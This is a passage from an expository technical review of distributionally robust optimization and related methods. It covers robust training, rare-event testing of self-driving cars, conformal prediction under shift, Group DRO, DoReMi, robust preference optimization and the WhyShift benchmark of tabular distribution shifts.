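Outside Duchi's group, Uesato and colleagues published a very similar method at the same time in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), and Carmon and colleagues described the two sets of results as comparable. The choice of images also affects robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a new selection of 500,000 images from the same collection improved it by a further 0.71 points, and the results suggested that more images help only if they resemble CIFAR-10.

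The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard now has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. It dates from 2024 and was still in first place in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its developers also used extra images, in this case 300 million synthetic ones. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 62.5% from 2019. Still, after seven years and with hundreds of times more data, the best model misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images.

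### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training can make a model worse on images that nobody has attacked. Raghunathan, Yang, Duchi and coauthors studied a toy version of this problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). In their example, robust training fits a staircase that is flat around each training point, while ordinary training fits a simpler curve. With few points, the staircase has higher error. More points close the gap, and people don't need to label them, because an ordinary model trained on a few labels is accurate enough to label the rest.

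This led back to robust self-training as a remedy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie, Yang, Duchi and Liang proved that this method removes the trade-off completely for linear regression. The robust model has no more ordinary error than the standard one, and its robust error is the lowest possible. The unlabelled points do this by pulling the robust model's predictions towards those of the standard model. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered both kinds of error compared with plain adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images.

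Robust training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images compared with ordinary training, though. In the experiments of Carmon and colleagues, the robust model was 6.7 points less accurate on these images than the ordinary model trained with the same extra images. The gap persisted in *VanillaBench* (2026), where no CIFAR-10 model trained against this type of attack beat an ordinary model of the same architecture, and the directly matched models fell short by 4.8 to 7.8 points. The theorem for linear regression evidently doesn't carry over to deep networks.

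### Estimating how often a car crashes

Someone has to find out how often a self-driving system fails, however it was trained. Crashes are so rare that road tests would take hundreds of millions of miles or more. Simulation is safer and faster, but dangerous events are rare there too. If one simulated drive in 100,000 ends in such an event, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes about ten million drives.

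O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous traffic more often than it occurs and then corrects for having done so. Let $p_0$ be the density of normal traffic, $p_\theta$ the density used for sampling, and $f(X)$ the shortest time to collision during drive $X$. The estimated probability that this time falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below is

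$$\widehat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{f(X_i)\le\tau\}.$$

If the sampler produces a certain kind of cut-in fifty times too often, each one counts for a fiftieth.

Finding a good $p_\theta$ is difficult. The cross-entropy method does it in rounds: it simulates a batch of drives, picks the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and repeats. In the highway tests, the sampler learned to box in the car under test and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. The method treats the driving system as a black box, so it also works for systems that steer by neural network.

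The learned sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. For a camera-based system, 50,000 weighted drives gave an estimate of 5.9 ± 1.8 dangerous events per 100,000 at the strictest threshold, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 from 50,000 ordinary drives, which cuts the variance by a factor of about six. These comparisons exclude the drives used to learn the sampler. Learning took 20,000 drives for the camera-based system and 500,000 for a simpler lidar-based one, whose final estimate used another 100,000. O'Kelly and colleagues also reported a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over road testing, but much of that comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

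*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability of even rarer failures. Its method constructs a sequence of distributions from normal conditions to failure, and estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next. A probability of one in 100,000 might become the product of five ratios of about one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. To work more efficiently, the method follows the gradient of the safety measure towards failures and trains a neural network to reshape neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the estimated ratios more accurate.

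With the same number of simulator calls, the relative mean-square errors were:

| Test | Failure probability | Naive sampling | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.010 |
| Simple car controller | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.095 |
| Racing game, first driver | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Racing game, second driver | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

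In theory, the advantage over naive sampling grows as failures get rarer. It disappears for common failures, and in a synthetic test naive sampling was more efficient when the failure probability was above about one in a thousand. Measuring rare failures matters because average scores can miss them. In the racing game, the two drivers averaged 903 and 899, but one failed badly more than twice as often as the other.

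These probabilities depend on the model of normal conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues learned theirs from videos of a single stretch of highway in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. If real drivers brake harder than the simulated ones, running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The 2020 paper warned that such a gap could cause overconfidence, and suggested DRO as one remedy, with the worst-case failure probability taken over an ambiguity set around the traffic model. The dangerous scenarios can still help engineers when the probabilities are wrong.

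### Prediction sets that allow for shift

Cauchois and Gupta built on conformal prediction, which turns a trained model's predictions into prediction sets without changing the model. It starts with a score for how badly a candidate answer fits an input, such as the distance between a candidate price and the predicted price. Held-out validation data are used to find the threshold below which 90% of the correct answers score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer that scores below this threshold. If the new data come from the same distribution as the validation data, the set contains the correct answer about 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets.

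Under distribution shift this promise fails. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, worked out how badly it can fail within an f-divergence ball and how to compensate. (The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the paper in 2024.) For the halved χ² divergence, a threshold that covers a share $\beta$ of the validation data covers at least

$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

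of the data from any distribution in the ball. (The preprint prints this next to the unhalved divergence, but it belongs to the halved one.) With $\rho=0.02$ and $\beta=0.9$, the square root is 0.06, so a 90% set may cover only 84%. Setting $\beta$ to about 94.5% brings the worst case back to 90%. If the true shift turns out to be 0.08, four times as large as planned, coverage can fall to about 85%, compared with 78% without the correction.

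The formula doesn't depend on the model or the data, because coverage, like the 0-1 loss, counts each prediction only as right or wrong. Hu and colleagues had used this property to criticize DRO, but here it helps by reducing the whole correction to a single number.

That number still depends on $\rho$, which Cauchois and colleagues chose by looking for parts of the validation data where the model already does badly. One version draws random directions in the space of inputs and, along each, finds the slice with the worst coverage among those that hold at least a given share of the data, such as a third. It then raises the threshold until coverage is adequate in nearly all directions, and uses the matching $\rho$. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the scores rise most, and protects against shifts in that direction. Both versions treat variation within the current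 data as a guide to future shift, as Duchi and Namkoong's rule of thumb for training does. Cauchois's team acknowledged that this is a heuristic. The search considers only X-shifts, so a large Y|X-shift could exceed the chosen radius without any sign of it in the validation data.

In a more realistic trial on newly collected test images, standard sets meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time did so for 88% of new CIFAR-10 images, and those meant to reach 90% reached 80% on new ImageNet images. The corrected sets contained the correct label more often under every way of choosing $\rho$, and weren't much larger.

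### Learning from several environments

If the data come from several hospitals or instruments, researchers can use the differences between them to measure how much conditions vary, instead of guessing a radius. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses these differences to build prediction sets. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets cover at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the examples in a new environment.

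The simpler of their two methods fits a model on some of the environments. In each remaining one, it finds the error threshold that covers a share $1-\alpha$ of the examples. It then picks one of these thresholds that is high enough for a share $1-\delta$ of those environments, with a small correction for their number. The other method, a form of jackknife, leaves out one environment at a time, which makes fuller use of the data. In tests, the jackknife gave smaller sets with 5 training environments, but the simpler method did better with 50.

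With $m$ environments left for calibration, the simpler method can't guarantee success in more than $m/(m+1)$ of new environments, which is two thirds when $m = 2$. This limit affected a test on electrodes that measure dopamine. Duchi and colleagues trained on five electrodes at a time and set $\delta$ to 0.33, because at smaller values the interval covered the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar.

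One unusual environment can also make the sets wide for all the others. Scaling each environment's threshold by a measure of how hard that environment is to predict made the sets smaller, but it requires some information about the new environment, such as a few labelled examples. The guarantee also assumes that the new environment is drawn in the same way as the old ones. That assumption may fail for an electrode in a human brain, even if it holds for another electrode from the same laboratory.

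## Where did the ideas spread, and do they help under real shifts?

The best-documented path from Duchi's group to language models starts with a paper from Hashimoto's time as a postdoc. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its users. People who get poor service leave and stop contributing data, so the next model serves people like them even worse.

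### Users who leave

Write $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ for that group's expected loss, $\nu(R_k)$ for the fraction who stay and $b_k$ for the newcomers. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

Under ERM, even two groups that start with equal sizes and losses can become unequal. Suppose half the users want the answer −1, the other half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the model's answer. ERM chooses the mean, 0, which gives both groups the same loss. If slightly more of the first group happen to stay, the mean moves towards −1, the second group's loss rises and more of its members leave. With a retention rate of $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

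Hashimoto and colleagues replaced ERM with χ² DRO, using Duchi and Namkoong's threshold on the losses. If the ball is large enough to cover a group with a share $\alpha$ of the users, the worst-case loss bounds that group's loss, so keeping it low protects the group without anyone having to identify its members. (Their radius, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, is larger than necessary. For a group of one tenth it is 81, when 9 is enough to cover every such group.) The bound is tight when the members of a group have similar losses, but loose when a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, because DRO then puts more weight on those people instead.

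The team built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers in their model of user departures. In the simulated service, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for Standard American English. Retention was simulated rather than observed in real users, and the workers typed assigned tweets instead of their own. Hashimoto and colleagues also advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

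### Naming the groups

Group DRO gives up that anonymity. The user assigns every training example to a group, and training minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made distributionally robust optimization (DRO) over groups work for large neural networks. They cited Duchi's papers for DRO but credited the group setting to Hu and colleagues and to Oren and colleagues.

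They used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can classify most images by the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

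At first, Group DRO mostly failed. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the worst case nothing to work on. The small groups do badly only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group of test examples was:

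| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO with early stopping scored 12 to 47 points higher on the worst group than ERM at its better setting. Its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than that of fully trained ERM. The worst-group gains were much larger than those DRO achieved on typewritten digits or COMPAS, but the researchers knew in advance which shortcut would fail and labelled the groups accordingly.

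### Choosing data for language models

The training data of a language model come with ready-made groups, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to decide how much of each to include. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with Group DRO, raising the weight of the sources on which it does worst relative to the reference model. Average the weights over the run.
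3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with those weights.

The loss is compared with that of a reference model because some text is hard for any model to predict. Using the raw loss would give such text more weight, even though training on it would improve the model little.

Training two models with 280 million parameters each determined how much text from each source went into training a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, the share of text from one web crawl rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also became better at predicting text from all 22 sources, including those whose shares fell. Training the small models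 took 8% of the computation used to train the large one.

The weights were less stable than these results suggest. A small model with 1 billion parameters gave more weight to a different web collection, and its weights helped the large model less. This small robust model also did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. On a second dataset, with eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did no better than equal weights, although a second round matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

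In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues cited Hashimoto's 2018 paper and two others from Duchi's group, but took their optimizer from Group DRO and older work by Arkadi Nemirovski. Percy Liang co-wrote Hashimoto's paper, Group DRO and DoReMi. DoReMi doesn't use the f-divergence ball, though, and it trains its final model with ERM.

### Preferences and reinforcement learning

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) drew on the f-divergence work more directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one to the other. Let $h$ measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does. The loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a scale, so the loss is high when the model favours the preferred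 answer much less than the reference model does. Xu and colleagues replaced the average loss with a worst case over a Kullback-Leibler ball in one version and a Wasserstein ball in another.

They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by a reward model, a program that scores answers, and evaluated them on different reward objectives. Both robust versions did better than DPO when the training and evaluation rewards differed. The test gives little evidence of how the methods would work with human preferences, since software supplied the preferences.

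A change in preferences is a Y|X-shift, because different users choose differently between the same two answers. A Kullback-Leibler ball can give more weight to recorded dissenting choices but can't add unrecorded ones. A Wasserstein ball might add them if the transport cost of changing an answer or a choice is finite. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this cost may not match what people consider similar, that preference labels can be systematically wrong, and that caution can lower average usefulness.

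Xu and colleagues cited Duchi, Namkoong and Levy for f-divergence DRO, so the influence there is explicit. For Wasserstein DRO they cited Mohajerin Esfahani, Kuhn and Gao, who worked outside Duchi's group. The Wasserstein approach has since spread further in language-model training. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a version by Sahu and Wells for another preference method, and *TPO* (2026) combines a Wasserstein objective with shifts between groups and between prompts. Sinha's adversarial training was an early use of Wasserstein DRO in deep learning, but Duchi's group can't take credit for the wider field. Namkoong lists a 2025 Python library for DRO written with Blanchet and others, so the two lines of work now overlap.

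Group DRO has also been applied to reinforcement learning that trains language models to reason. In this training, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and the attempts that score above average are reinforced. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them and updated the groups as the model improved. One version of their method gives more weight to groups with high losses. The other keeps the average number of attempts fixed but gives more attempts to the groups where they most reduce noise in training.

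Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,100 problems. The share of test problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% with the first version and by 9% to 11% with the second. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would take a model from 50% to 55%. They adopted the objective from Sagawa's team, but their results concern mathematical reasoning after more efficient training, not protection against a shift.

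### How much change can a conclusion survive?

All these methods need a radius or a list of groups. In operations research, Namkoong, Yuanzhe Ma and Peter Glynn (2025) worked on the reverse problem, which starts from the highest acceptable loss $y$ and looks for the smallest shift that reaches it:

$$\inf_Q\ \big\{D(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\big\}.$$

In the hospital example from the beginning, one patient in ten is rural. If the limit on loss is 0.25, Model A reaches it when the rural share rises to 19%, a χ² divergence of 0.09. Model B reaches it only at a rural share of 50%, a divergence of 1.78. A hospital manager can probably name an acceptable error rate more easily than a radius. The divergence needed to reach a limit $y$ is harder to estimate when $y$ is high, because it then depends on rare, large losses.

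Sookyo Jeong and Namkoong applied worst-case analysis to medical and policy studies. An average treatment effect can hide harm to some people, so they look for the subpopulation of a given size with the least favourable effect. Suppose a treatment improves a health score by 2 points for 70% of participants and lowers it by 1 point for the rest. The average effect is 1.1 points. It stays positive in every subpopulation with more than 45% of participants, but a smaller one can have no benefit on average. Namkoong's talk slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, give an example about Medicaid and doctor visits in which the finding fails for subpopulations as large as 80% of participants.

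### Splitting a loss of accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method for finding which kind of shift caused a model to fail in a new setting. It needs only enough labelled examples from that setting to evaluate a model, not to train one.

The difficulty is that one can compare the relation of outcome to input only for inputs that occur in both places. DISDE therefore defines a shared distribution $S$ over inputs. If an input has density $p$ in the training data and $q$ in the target data, its density under $S$ is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is high only where both are. With $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the two places, the increase in loss splits into

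$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y|X\text{-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{X-shift}}.$$

Suppose the training data are 80% young people and 20% old, and the target data are the reverse. The model's loss is 0.1 on the young and 0.3 on the old in the training data, and 0.2 and 0.4 in the target data. The shared distribution is half young and half old. The average loss is 0.14 on the training data, 0.20 on the shared distribution with the training losses, 0.30 on the shared distribution with the target losses, and 0.36 on the target data. The three terms are the differences between these averages, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.06.

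In practice, a classifier learns to distinguish training inputs from target inputs, and its predicted probabilities determine the weights for $S$. Inputs it can't confidently assign to either group get the most weight.

Each term suggests a different remedy. If the first term is large, the target has more of the hard cases already in the training data, so reweighting may be enough. If the third is large, the model needs data on unfamiliar inputs. If the middle term is large, it needs new variables or labels from the target setting. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the drop to a Y|X-shift, which they had created by leaving out education. Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

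DISDE can also show why a robust method fails. On satellite images, the team examined a network trained to learn features that look alike in the training and target data. This training reduced the loss from X-shift, but the same features now predicted different outcomes in the two datasets, and the network was no better than ERM overall.

### The test on tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), by Liu, Wang and colleagues including Namkoong, uses DISDE and provides the strongest evidence so far against DRO as a general remedy. Its benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five tabular datasets, mostly from the US census. The table gives seven of its shifts. The last column measures how well a configuration's accuracy in the original location predicted its accuracy in the new one, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

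| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Share of loss from changed outcomes for the same inputs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
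| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Y|X-shifts accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. (Liu and colleagues' introduction gives the share as 80% without a threshold. They also give 169 as the number of all pairs in the seven settings, so it is unclear how many lost more than 8 points.) *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* reports the same pattern across 7,650 pairs, but that study also used census data and shares an author, so it is not an independent check.

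No method was consistently best, as the rankings changed from one shift to another. DRO methods were especially sensitive to their settings. Decision tree ensembles did comparatively well but still lost a lot of accuracy.

The group then enlarged the study. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on eight datasets and 172 pairs, and found that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the radius of the ambiguity set or the set itself, which has received most of theorists' effort.

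### A bound is not a gain on every shift

A defender of DRO can answer that the theory guarantees a bound on loss, not higher accuracy in Louisiana. Apart from sampling error, a model's expected loss on any distribution in the ball will not exceed the worst-case value. In exchange, the model can do worse than a standard one when the worst case doesn't occur, as model B does on the hospital's original mix of patients. A handful of real states is unlikely to include the worst distribution in the ball.

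This reply is right about the theorem, but the theorem doesn't make DRO a good default for tabular data. The bound applies only if the new setting lies inside the ball, and a ball wide enough to include a large Y|X-shift may give a bound too high to be useful. The theorem also compares only models of one type, so the most robust linear model can still have a higher loss than an ordinary tree ensemble in every state.

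Namkoong's team checked the worst outcomes as well as the typical ones. According to the slides, DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state, and its worst-case distributions didn't resemble the real targets. When the team trained tree ensembles on one of these worst-case distributions, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but accuracy across the states fell sharply.

Namkoong still considers DRO useful when the likely shift can be described concisely, as with fairness across demographic groups, and the Group DRO results fit that view. For other cases, Namkoong proposes studying real shifts first and building the ambiguity set from them. The slides describe an attempt to do this for the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance changed most. Allowing only some variables to shift changed accuracy a lot, but the result depended heavily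 on which variables the team chose.

### From robust training to better data

In the same slides, Namkoong argues that better data can do more than better algorithms. An income model trained in California did better in Puerto Rico after the team added language as a variable. For ImageNet, he concludes that only larger training sets provide robustness, not changes to the training algorithm. Data cost money, so the next problem is deciding which data to collect.

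Namkoong's research now centres on understanding and reducing uncertainty in AI systems. On 5 December 2024, Namkoong wrote that these systems extrapolate unreliably, and that making them safer and more capable requires understanding what they are uncertain about and then choosing actions that reduce that uncertainty. Namkoong proposes using an autoregressive model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. The model can fill in missing outcomes many times. If the results differ widely, the model's uncertainty is high, and collecting the real outcomes may be worthwhile.

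One project from 2024 developed a way to choose which examples people should label to evaluate a model on unfamiliar data. Another, from 2025, addresses the same problem as DoReMi, which is how to mix a language model's training data. Namkoong and coauthors estimate how much they can learn about large training runs from small ones, and use the estimates to decide which run to do next, rather than using a worst case.
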